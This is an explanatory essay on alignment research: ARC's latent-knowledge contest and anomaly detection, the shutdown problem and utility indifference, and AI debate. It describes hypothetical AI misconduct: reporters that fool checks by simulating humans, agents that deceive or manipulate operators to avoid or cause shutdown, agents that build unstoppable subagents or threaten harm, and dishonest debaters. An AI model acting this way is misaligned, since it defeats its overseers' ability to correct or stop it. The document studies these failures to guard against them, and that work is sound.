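With a direct translator, step 3 should change the predictor's representation of the trapdoor itself, so after step 4 the robber gets through and the story makes sense. With a human simulator, the edit should change only the footage and leave the earlier events as they were.

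This would be easier to do properly if each answer depended on a small, fixed set of variables, but ARC doubts that such a set exists in general. A predictor that keeps a list of claims may store a given fact in a different place each time, depending on which other claims it recorded first, so an honest reporter has to be able to search for it.

A bad reporter can use the same freedom to detect the intervention. It monitors one fixed part of the predictor's computation, which ARC calls the signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of a hypothetical and simulates a person looking at the footage and answering questions about that hypothetical. Writing "the trapdoor jammed" into the signal is a much smaller edit than a realistic change to the trapdoor, so the search in step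 3 selects it. The answers in step 5 are then plausible by construction.

### A sequence of reporters

Three winning entries proposed reaching a powerful predictor through a series of weaker ones, with a reporter for each. Direct translation may be the simplest way to answer questions about the weakest predictor. The developers then penalise the complexity of the *change* from each reporter to the next. If the steps are small enough, updating an honest reporter should always be simpler than replacing it with a human simulator. ARC connects this to a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because small updates are enough to keep it so.

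The sequence breaks when a predictor acquires a second way of predicting. In the Game of Life, a predictor might track individual cells and later start tracking whole moving objects as well, with no obvious halfway stage between the two. The predictor itself can change smoothly, by averaging the two forecasts and slowly raising the weight on the new one:

forecast = (1 − w) × old method + w × new method

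The reporter can't change so smoothly. Suppose a translator for the new method takes 1,000 lines of code and a human simulator takes 100. Even when w is only 1%, an honest reporter needs all 1,000 lines to translate the new method. Training would add the simulator instead, producing a reporter whose honesty depends on how the predictor represents a given fact.

One possible reply is that the predictor may already contain a translator between the two methods, which the reporter could borrow. ARC answers that it already assumes translation is more complex than either method, so it can easily also assume that the predictor gains more by improving the new method than by learning to translate. These assumptions are consistent, but the argument now depends on a quantitative guess about what training rewards.

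### The other families

| Proposal | What defeats it |
|---|---|
| Penalise reporters that another model could use to predict human beliefs | A human simulator scrambled so that nobody can reuse its parts |
| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter reads | What people will believe can take less reading to work out than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The compressed version records what a person would believe |
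| Let the predictor delegate work to an AI that reasons in human terms | The reporter invents a world containing a computer that runs whatever calculation the predictor needs |
| Train on a series of ever more careful evaluators | The reporter imitates some later evaluator who can still be fooled |
| Train in simulations where the truth is known | Realistic simulations are too hard to build, and honesty may not carry over to the real world |
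| Keep only reporters that agree with each other | If training favours human simulators, they will agree too |

The counterexample to compression is the weakest of these. In its simplest form, the bad compressor has to list every possible world, and ARC says it is unclear whether a feasible version exists. ARC expects the best compressor in practice to translate directly in some places and imitate human judgment in others.

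### Why did the entries converge?

ARC was impressed by the submissions, some of which contained tricks or counterexamples new to it. But most explored approaches it had also considered, and it wrote that it had "underestimated how much convergence there would be". By my count, its list of prizewinners by family has 29 entries, and 16 of them propose making the reporter useful to a second AI.

This could mean that the space of ideas is small. But when ARC announced the contest, it described the space of strategies as large and said it had explored only a small fraction of it. It also offered $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered, if the proposal was promising enough or took a new idea to break. No prize exceeded $20,000. ARC drew a similar conclusion from a later contest on two mathematical problems. When nobody solved either completely, it wrote in *Matrix completion prize results*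 that the problems were hard and that it was probably not overlooking a simple solution.

The contest on latent knowledge supports that conclusion much less well, because ARC had told entrants which approaches it thought were promising. They had a long report describing nine strategies and what was wrong with each. ARC also told them that better data alone probably wouldn't work, that it was most interested in penalties on a model's internal structure, and that it would hold clever penalties on behaviour to a higher standard. It offered feedback on rough outlines by email. A major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem, so ARC was also willing to pay for ideas it already had. Entrants therefore had little reason to try unusual approaches.

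Even the most popular family of proposals is close to an idea in the report. The report argued that a good translator contains information about the predictor, and training a second AI to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers is a way to measure that information. But ARC was surprised even though it knew what it had published. Steering by the report seems to me the better of the two explanations, though a contest whose entrants had seen the problem without the nine strategies would have been a fairer test.

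### From reporters to explanations

ARC's own work then moved away from penalties that separate two kinds of reporter. The new approach, which ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection, was to explain why a model behaves as it does and to notice when the explanation stops applying. For example, in training, the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If a proposed action would make the camera show a diamond for some other reason, the developers should treat that action as suspect. This method would not need a reporter to answer questions, so there would be no human simulator to rule out.

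ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three challenges: defining precisely what an explanation is, finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour happened *because of* a given explanation. ARC had some intuition for why the first and third should be possible and expected significant progress within six months. It had no such intuition for finding explanations, which it named as the main technical risk.

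These explanations are heuristic arguments, which support a conclusion without proving it. For example, mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, although nobody has a proof. A number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n. If n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)², and the sum of these probabilities over all n is infinite. A better argument could overturn this one, but without some reason for primes not to occur two apart, it would be very strange if there were only finitely many pairs.

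The mathematician Timothy Gowers has a general principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. In 2025 ARC proposed a formal version for a restricted setting in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. For example, if a reversible circuit on strings of N bits behaves like a random permutation, the chance that it returns every string unchanged is 1/(2^N)!, or one in 40,320 for just three bits. So if a large, random-looking circuit does return every string unchanged, we should expect some structure to explain it. ARC hopes that the same is true of a neural network that does something a random network wouldn't do, and that a search run alongside training could find the explanation.

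### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on this agenda at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical of it. He wrote *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) with ARC's support to explain why, and ARC points readers to it from its website. He puts the chance of the ambitious plan working at about 0% and reports that his former colleagues usually said 10–20%.

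Some of Matolcsi's doubts are mathematical. The Hadamard conjecture is simple to state and mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the explanation, which Matolcsi calls an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda.

He worries more about facts that have no explanation inside the model. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and the rest of the explanation lies in American history. ARC has to accept such regularities as brute facts. But if it also accepts "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact about the data, it has explained away the behavior it wanted to examine.

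The search could also fail in the opposite way, by explaining too much. Suppose a model contains the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its computation deriving Newton's theory before it reaches anything related to deception. Matolcsi saw no way to direct the search towards explanations the model already contains.

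He raises a similar problem about goals. People explain why a shop's shelves are full by saying that competent staff are trying to keep them that way. If ARC accepts that the cameras show a diamond because a competent AI is trying to make them show one, that explanation fits whether the AI is guarding the diamond or hacking the cameras.

An ARC researcher replied that brute facts could perhaps wait until there was a working notion of explanation, but later conceded that no realistic application could avoid them. In 2026 another researcher, who had recently returned to ARC, gave the bolder answer that ARC now hopes to explain everything in a purely computational system and to learn brute facts only about the data the system receives. ARC prefers these facts to be simple. "Obama follows Barack" takes very few parameters to state, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated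 as the model, so a sensible learning procedure would not learn it as a basic fact about the world.

In the reply, the researcher also drops the idea of choosing which behaviours to explain. ARC would instead learn one explanation, roughly as large as the network, that helps answer typical questions about the network. Unimportant details would be left to the computation done for each question. The researcher acknowledges that someone must still choose which facts about the outside world to model. Matolcsi thanked the researcher but said he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with the update.

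### Where ARC's agenda stands in 2026

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) is one ARC researcher's personal account of the current plan. ARC would watch a network during training, record each piece of structure as it forms, and use the record to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic. Developers would then train the network to lower the estimate. ARC wants to watch the training because cryptographers think it is possible to scramble a finished program so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from running it. ARC had raised the same possibility against contest entries that tried to recognise a human simulator by its parts.

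The estimates have to be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not fully defined. The rough rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a function equals +1 or −1 on each of the 2^30 whole numbers up to about a billion, and its values on 1,000 of them add up to 60. Sampling estimates the function's average as 60/1,000, or 0.06. A mechanistic estimator might start from a heuristic argument that the values cancel out, and correct it only for the numbers it has checked, which gives 60/2^30, or about 0.00000006. If the true average is far from zero, ARC expects there to be a reason, which would have to be supplied to the estimator. A long run of good behaviour would then count for little by itself if an AI behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

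So far ARC has such estimates for networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (MLPs are a simple type of neural network) reports that they beat sampling when the networks are wide, and describes this result as part of the base case of a proof by induction. The methods break down as the networks get deeper, and ARC has opened another contest to improve them, with at least $100,000 in prizes in the later rounds. Entrants write a program that estimates a random network's average output, and ARC scores it by its error within a computing limit (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). This requires much less judgment than the 2022 contest did, but a random network has no latent knowledge to elicit.

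ARC still has to extend the method to trained networks. The same researcher writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying structure and feeding it to an estimator, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC has mostly set aside mechanistic anomaly detection for now. It depends on checking whether a behaviour happened for the usual reason. ARC once expected this check to be one of the easier parts, but nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined conjecture.

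## What is wrong with making an agent indifferent to its off switch?

ARC's schemes are meant to reveal when an AI is doing something its owners would not want. The owners then have to be able to switch it off. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, because it expects to achieve less of the goal once it is off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) turned this into a small mathematical problem.

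"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its developers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. The paper looks most closely at utility indifference, which adjusts the agent's utility function so that it expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the off switch, and proves that this scheme fails.

### The shutdown problem

The model has three steps:

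1. The agent takes a first action, a1.
2. The programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which.
3. The agent takes a final action, a2.

The agent chooses whatever maximises the expected value of a utility function U, which gives a number to every possible course of events. The programmers build U from two parts. UN is the normal goal, their first attempt at writing down what they want, and it may contain mistakes. US is the shutdown goal, which rewards stopping safely. (Writing US is hard in itself. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it dropped everything at once, and might need days to leave the site safe. Soares and colleagues assume that someone has solved this.) The combined function should meet five requirements:

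1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises UN.

An agent that is penalised for deception, for blocking the shutdown button and so on, but still gains from avoiding shutdown, would search for a method that the penalties don't cover. Soares and colleagues think it is already a mistake for developers to run a search that would harm them if it succeeded, even if they expect it to fail. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They want a utility function that never gives the agent an incentive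 to avoid shutdown.

### A fixed reward for shutting down

Suppose the agent gets a fixed reward c if it shuts down after a press, and less if it carries on. The normal goal is worth 100 to it if nobody presses the button, and the programmers press it half the time. The agent's expected value is:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × c = 50 + 0.5c

Now suppose that it can deceive the programmers at a cost of 1 unit, which cuts the chance of a press to 10%:

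0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × c = 89.1 + 0.1c

Deception is the better choice whenever c is below 97.75. If the agent can instead spend 1 unit to raise the chance of a press to 90%, it expects 9.9 + 0.9c, which is better whenever c is above 100.25. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general form as their first two theorems. The second failure could be very dangerous, because an agent that wants the reward but can't reach the button might do something harmful so that the programmers press it.

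The safe range in this example is narrow, and it shrinks towards 100 as manipulation gets easier. To set c to 100, the programmers would need to know in advance what the agent will be able to achieve, and they usually won't. The number also changes. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery has more to lose from a shutdown, and one that has had a run of bad luck may prefer to be shut down.

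The compensation must also be calculated from the right moment. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers a naive version in which the compensation equals the reward the agent would expect after reaching a state with a working button. The agent may then still gain by avoiding such states or by turning itself into an agent that has no button.

### The indifference correction

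Utility indifference replaces the fixed reward with a correction, f(a1), that depends on the agent's first action:

U = UN if nobody presses the button

U = US + f(a1) if somebody does

f(a1) = E[UN | no press; a1] − E[US | press; a1]

The first term of f, vN(a1), is the value the agent expects under the normal goal if it takes action a1 and nobody then presses the button. The second term, vS(a1), is the value it expects under the shutdown goal if somebody does press it. The correction makes up for any value the agent would lose by shutting down and removes any value it would gain.

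Let p be the chance of a press after a1. The agent's expected value is then:

(1 − p) × vN + p × (vS + vN − vS) = vN

The chance of a press no longer affects the agent's expected utility, so the agent would not give up any utility just to make a press more or less likely. After a press, the agent can no longer change f(a1), so it picks the final action that does best under US and shuts down, which satisfies requirement 1.

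Before that, it ranks its first actions by vN alone, so it chooses exactly as an agent with the plain goal UN would if that agent were certain nobody would ever press the button. Both flaws that Soares and colleagues found follow from this.

### Subsystems that nobody can stop

Suppose the agent is starting a construction project and must write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It can include a command that safely stops the machines when somebody presses the button. Writing the command takes a little time, which lowers UN by 1 unit. Without the command, the machines would keep running after the button is pressed, an outcome worth minus one million under US.

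| | With the stop command | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses, vN | 99 | 100 |
| Value of the shutdown under US, vS | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction, f = vN − vS | 99 | 1,000,100 |
| Total if somebody presses, vS + f | 99 | 100 |

The agent leaves the command out. It expects to be 1 unit better off even if somebody presses the button, because the correction fully compensates for the disaster. Theorem 6 in *Corrigibility* generalises this result. The agent prefers the action with the higher vN, however small the gain and however large the loss under US. The same applies to the agent's own code. It would not accept the slightest inconvenience to keep its shutdown behaviour when it rewrites itself, so the proposal completely fails Requirement 4.

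Adjusting the formula slightly won't help. A pure maximiser of UN would not use any resources to prepare for a shutdown, so an agent that behaves exactly like one until the button is pressed can't either. Requirements 4 and 5 therefore conflict until someone specifies how much of the normal goal the agent should give up to stay stoppable. Soares and colleagues note that staying stoppable should not take absolute priority, because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down.

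### Managing the news

The second flaw is stranger. The agent is about to observe a coin toss, and UN gives it 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it simply watches, it expects:

vN = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

It could instead build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays up only when the coin has landed heads:

vN = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

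So the agent builds the arm. The coin is still fair, and half the time the arm will press the button, but the correction then gives the agent what it would have expected without a press, which is now 10. The agent is indifferent to how often somebody presses the button but cares a great deal about when.

This breaks requirement 3. If an arm already exists that presses the button when a coin lands heads, the agent has a reason to dismantle it, which breaks requirement 2.

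With higher stakes, an agent could take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown in all but the best outcome. If it can't reach the button, it could commit itself to doing damage whenever an outcome is worse than expected, so that the programmers press the button. If it expects them to shut it down after some event that UN rates very highly, it has a reason to change their minds beforehand.

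Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which tells people to choose the action they would be most pleased to learn they had taken. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory as an irrational policy of "managing the news". Soares and colleagues thought that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix this flaw. The first flaw looked harder to them, because compensating the agent for what it loses in a shutdown is fairly central to the method.

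### Patches

Armstrong proposed indifference in a 2010 report, and Arbital's *Utility indifference* follows the attempts to make it work. His original correction was the agent's maximum expected utility under the normal goal minus its maximum expected utility under the shutdown goal. This number changes as the agent makes a series of decisions. Either the agent disapproves of its future self using a different number, or the formula accounts for the changes and the shutdown goal cancels out, as it did with the heavy machinery. Arbital credits this argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, and says that a minus sign in front of a utility function should always arouse suspicion.

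According to Soares and colleagues, a later variant by Armstrong avoids the first flaw. But the agent then acts as if it had false beliefs, which may lead it to take bad gambles.

A cruder way to get rid of the minus sign is to weigh the two goals in fixed proportions:

0.75 × E[UN | no press; a] + 0.25 × E[US | press; a]

The shutdown goal now counts in the agent's favour, so the agent would give up some of its score to keep its machinery stoppable. However, it still manages the news, meaning that it acts as if arranging for a good sign could cause a good outcome. In Arbital's example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. Three quarters of the agent's score depends only on the case where nobody presses the button, and in that case the asteroid has missed.

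Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered using the real probability of a press as the weight, and looking for an action that remains best given the probability it produces. In a simplified version of their rule, the agent in the asteroid example keeps switching between two plans. If it plans to press if the asteroid hits, a press becomes 99% likely. With that weight on the shutdown goal, it prefers to press only if the asteroid misses. That makes a press 1% likely, and with the new weight it prefers the first plan again.

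Their actual proposal cuts the link between the button and whatever would normally cause a press. The agent evaluates each goal as if something from outside had set the button, so it gains nothing by tying the button to an asteroid or a coin. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) gives a concrete version with a hidden die. On one very unlikely roll, a mechanism jams the button so that it can't go down. On another, equally unlikely roll, the button goes down by itself. Otherwise it works normally. The agent's utility counts UN only when the button is jammed and US only when it goes down by itself. Pushing the button makes no difference in either case, so the agent has no reason to press or guard it, but it does have a reason to prepare for both cases.

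This removes both of the original flaws and adds two new ones. Suppose that people try to press the button half the time, and somebody offers the agent a bet that counts only if the button stays up. The agent wins 3 if they tried to press it and loses 1 if they didn't. The agent reasons as if the button were jammed, so that trying to press it makes no difference. It therefore values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 and accepts. But the button nearly always works, so if it stays up, almost certainly nobody tried to press it and the agent loses 1.

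The second new flaw is worse. If people press a jammed button and nothing happens, they will try to stop the agent some other way, perhaps with bombs. The agent cares about UN in exactly those cases, so it has a reason to prevent any bombing in advance, for instance by manipulating people psychologically. Taylor attributed both flaws to the agent ignoring almost all of the real probability, and was unsure whether any version of indifference could avoid this.

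Some simple learning agents are indifferent by accident. Armstrong and Laurent Orseau studied whether an agent that people sometimes interrupt will learn to avoid interruptions. A Q-learning agent does not, because it values each situation by the best thing it could do next and ignores the chance that somebody will stop it from doing that. An agent that learns from what actually happened to it may start to avoid the situations that come before an interruption, though a small change to the algorithm fixes that. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports Armstrong's result that this sort of ignorance is in a certain sense equivalent to indifference. But Orseau and Armstrong assume an agent that can't modify itself, so they don't address whether it would keep its shutdown code.

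### Obedient agents and misled operators

Two later papers stay closer to the original method. In 2017, Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke wrote about indifference as a way to manage agents' rewards. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, identifies requirement 4 as the one that the 2015 designs provably fail to meet. Holtman also discusses agents that learn from people's corrections. People don't have to overcome such an agent's interest in protecting its goal, but the agent gains by persuading them to make dangerous amendments that remove obstacles to a higher score.

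Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, list both papers under utility indifference but don't analyse Holtman's construction separately. They credit the method with removing the incentive to influence the shutdown instruction, but say it leaves three problems unsolved. The agent need not look after equipment that matters only during a shutdown, it may create subagents that nobody can stop, and it need not ensure that the instruction it receives is the right one.

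The third problem is new. Carey and Everitt illustrate it with a chatbot that a developer has trained to keep people talking. The user can be in control only if the chatbot closes when asked *and* hasn't manipulated the user into not asking. Their definition of a controllable agent therefore has three parts:

- The agent is obedient, so it shuts down whenever the human asks.
- It ensures vigilance, which means that the human asks for a shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse, as far as the human can tell from the available information.
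- It is cautious, so that a shutdown at any point would not be expected to leave the human worse off than a neutral baseline. Otherwise the agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

The causal version of indifference does better than the original on obedience. Under the causal version, the agent prepares for both instructions, so it preserves its ability to obey if it can. Under the original, it stays able to obey only if the first move that looks best under UN happens to leave obedience possible, which is a much stronger assumption.

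Neither version ensures vigilance, because an agent that is indifferent to which instruction it gets has no incentive to make sure the instruction is correct. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, the operator would prefer a shutdown half the time and asks for one in exactly those cases, unless the agent manipulates them. Manipulation earns the agent slightly more under its normal goal, so both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the operator and then obey whatever instruction arrives. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, while shutting down would have given 0.

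Carey and Everitt also offer an algorithm that works by definition, because it maximises the agent's goal subject to all three conditions. But two of those conditions, vigilance and caution, depend on what is good for the human, so the algorithm needs the human's true utility function. They concede that developers who had that function could build an agent to maximise it instead.

| Version | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
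|---|---|---|
| Correction of 2015 | Paying to change the chance of a press | Unstoppable subsystems, managing the news, misled operators |
| Armstrong's later variant | Unstoppable subsystems | Acting on false beliefs |
| Fixed proportions | Unstoppable subsystems | Managing the news |
| Causal versions | Unstoppable subsystems, managing the news | Bad bets, resistance to other ways of stopping the agent, misled operators |

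### Making shutdown the goal

Soares and colleagues suspected that no simple combination of U_N and U_S would meet their requirements, and that a solution might mean giving up utility maximisation altogether. Later proposals drop one or another of their assumptions.

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson drop requirement 3. They propose AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, so that an agent that escapes its developers' control would switch itself off instead of acquiring power. To get work out of such an agent, developers would have to make shutdown depend on the work. The main objection is the second theorem of 2015, on rewards that are too high. An agent with this goal that can't reach the switch can threaten people or do damage until they press it. Goldstein and Robinson think developers can overcome this problem. Their case is most convincing for agents that are too weak to do much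 damage or always able to reach their own switch.

### Preferences with gaps

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked how far the problem extends beyond particular formulas. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Thornley's main theorem. Suppose an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and these options lead to a press with probabilities of 50%, 10% and 90%. If the agent prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects with one, it reliably tries to prevent a press, because this raises its chance of the better prospect from 50% to 90%. If it has the opposite preference, it reliably tries to cause one.

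The theorem rests on six assumptions. Most are familiar principles of rational choice, such as having transitive preferences and preferring higher chances of better outcomes. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not the tampering itself.

Under these assumptions, an agent will leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two prospects. Indifference is one way to have no preference, but any small bonus on one side ends it, which is why the 2015 correction had to change with every lottery win. Thornley instead proposes a gap in the agent's preferences. A person who can't decide between two very different jobs usually still can't decide after one employer adds £10 to the salary. Likewise, an agent with a gap between being on and being off would still have no preference after a lottery win, so nobody would have to recalculate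 a correction.

Thornley puts the gaps between histories of different lengths. The agent may prefer one five-step history to another, but never a five-step history to a two-step one. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. They scored the agents on two measures:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) × log2 Pr(l)

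Usefulness = Σ Pr(l) × (coins collected in games of length l ÷ the most possible in that length)

Both sums run over the possible lengths l, and Pr(l) is the probability that the agent's game has length l. Neutrality is highest when every length is equally likely. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that an agent can score perfectly on the second measure while forgoing large gains. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a two-step game, or press the button to extend the game to five steps and collect 100. An ordinary agent always presses and collects 100. The neutral agent presses half the time and averages 50.5. Both get a perfect usefulness score, because each does as well as possible in whatever time it has. The loss has no upper limit, since the longer game could contain any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure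 differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

This is a real drawback, but much of it comes from the requirements. Requirement 2 rules out an agent that always presses the button to put off its shutdown. Thorstad would avoid the drawback by requiring less of agents. He wants them to accept shutdown requests when their actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, and doesn't mind if they encourage a shutdown in such cases.

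Thorstad also doubts that the theorem shows this narrower task to be difficult. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting in the street but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once somebody has asked, because the request is evidence that continuing would be bad. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same idea, with an agent that knows its estimate of utility may be wrong. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also object to defying a request, which violates Thornley's sixth assumption. To argue that the problem is hard, somebody would have to argue that agents will care very little about what people want, and Thorstad finds no such argument in the theorem.

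That is a fair point about how likely the failure is, but it is less useful to a developer who wants a guarantee. Soares and colleagues started from the possibility that the agent's goal is wrong. Their example is an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction, which would listen to complaints to learn which drugs people like best but would still resist attempts to stop it drugging them.

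A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) addresses how likely a trained agent is to shut down. They suppose that the agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that performs perfectly in training, and that it then faces a new situation where it can choose to shut down. If the agent is patient enough, any reward function that favours shutting down can be turned into one that favours staying on by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state that the agent can keep returning to. The new function fits the training data just as well, so the chance that the agent shuts down is at most a half, and adding more states of this kind can make it as low as one likes.

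Thorstad answers that trained systems apply what they have learned to unfamiliar situations. A person who has learned not to steal won't take an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one before. The assumption of equal chances is indeed the weak point, since it implies that training teaches an agent nothing about situations it hasn't met.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for gaps in an agent's preferences. In its model, a human sends the agent preferences together with a shutdown instruction, and the agent can block or cause that instruction. One of the paper's conditions is that the agent's preferences about its work and its preferences about shutdown should be independent of each other. Non-Archimedean utilities are those where no amount of one good makes up for a loss of another.

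### Ranked goals

The most ambitious recent claim relies on a ranking of that kind. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) presents what its abstract calls the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. In each round, the agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or turn itself off. It adds up five scores, in descending order of weight: deferring to the human, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task.

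Suppose the weights are 10, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. Waiting for approval scores 1 for deference and every other move scores −1, a difference of 20 after multiplying by the weight of 10. The other four weighted scores together can't differ by more than 18, so the agent always waits. Nayebi proves that an agent whose weights have suitable gaps meets all the 2015 requirements that apply to a single round, and extends the result to many rounds, allowing for errors in learning the scores.

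Nayebi says this is not a ready-made solution for current language models, because developers would still have to find ways of learning the five scores. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent that a hacker has altered will ever misbehave. Checking a limited number of steps is still feasible.

The guarantees also depend on strong assumptions. Nayebi's agent waits for approval before every action, whereas the 2015 agent was supposed to work on its own until somebody pressed the button. Requirement 4 holds because Nayebi defines the creation of a subagent so that the subagent inherits the same five scores. It isn't clear that this definition covers an agent that writes control software for a crane as part of its ordinary work, which was the case for which indifference failed.

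The theorem for many rounds has a further condition, and it is very restrictive. Let γ be the agent's discount factor, the value it puts on the next round relative to this one. Let M be the sum of the weights, with the last one multiplied by the most that the task can be worth. The theorem compares three safety margins, calculated from the weights, with the agent's stake in the future:

each margin > 2M × γ / (1 − γ)

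One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times the fourth weight because the first three weights are larger. The condition can therefore hold only if γ / (1 − γ) is below 1/8, which means γ is below 1/9. For such an agent, all future rounds together count for less than an eighth of the present one, so it has little reason to resist shutdown in the first place.

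## Can a debater win with a flawed argument nobody can refute?

Nayebi's agent waits for human approval before it acts, which helps only if the human can judge what they are approving. People can't do that when an AI's plan depends on more reasoning than they have time to follow. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, is meant for questions the judge could not settle alone.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei describe debate as a zero-sum game between two AI agents. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human then judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. Developers train the agents by having them play against themselves. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, so that honesty is the better way to win.

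### Following one line of argument

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge working alone can only handle questions whose supporting arguments are short enough to check in full, a class called NP. Irving and colleagues showed that two perfect debaters could lead the same judge to the right answer on any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time. Theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

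A board game shows how debate can let a judge settle a question too large to check directly. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win in a game with 40 moves left and 30 choices at each. The game could go about 10^59 ways, too many for anyone to read through. In a debate, one AI plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge watches a single game. If both play perfectly, White wins that game exactly when White can force a win.

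Recursive debate does the same with ordinary claims. One debater splits a claim into subclaims that together support it. The other disputes one of these, the first debater splits that one in turn, and they continue until they reach a statement simple enough for the judge to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, the opponent disputes a call to a library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library the company runs. The judge can look that up without understanding the program.

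If every claim splits in two, twenty rounds of debate end at one of about a million statements, and the judge checks only that one. That single check is enough as long as the honest debater always knows which half to dispute.

### The trials of 2020

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes trials with human debaters and judges. The questions came from physics, and one debater had to defend a wrong answer. The judges had to be able to follow an argument but unable to answer the questions themselves. The first judges, recruited online, often paid little attention or reasoned poorly. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who got all five questions right on a critical reasoning test and at least one wrong on an easy physics quiz. Debaters could also ask a "question-definer", who did not see the debate, what a problem's wording meant.

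The trials worked much like ARC's builder–breaker game. When dishonest debaters found a way to win, the researchers changed the rules to stop it.

| Weakness | New rule |
|---|---|
| Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered away from their weak points | Both sides state explicit claims and objections, and one disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round |
| All of a debater's claims were true but together they misled | Each round includes the question of which answer its claims support, and the debaters can dispute that too |
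| It was unclear what it meant for a claim to be true | The judge decides which of two answers is better |
| Debaters made vague statements and chose a meaning later | Cross-examination |
| A debater kept returning to the same question, so the debate never ended | Choosing the next claim costs a debater a little of its score |
| Overconfident debaters beat accurate ones | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, not for wins |
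| Debaters could not express how one answer depended on another | Debaters take the earlier answers in an argument as given when they judge the later ones |

Under another of these rules, cross-examination, developers save a copy of an AI debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute. A dishonest debater must therefore settle all the details in advance, where the opponent can attack them, or risk giving contradictory answers. People can't be copied, so in the trials with human debaters, a teammate who had read the debate only up to the original statement could answer instead. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, again assuming perfect debaters.

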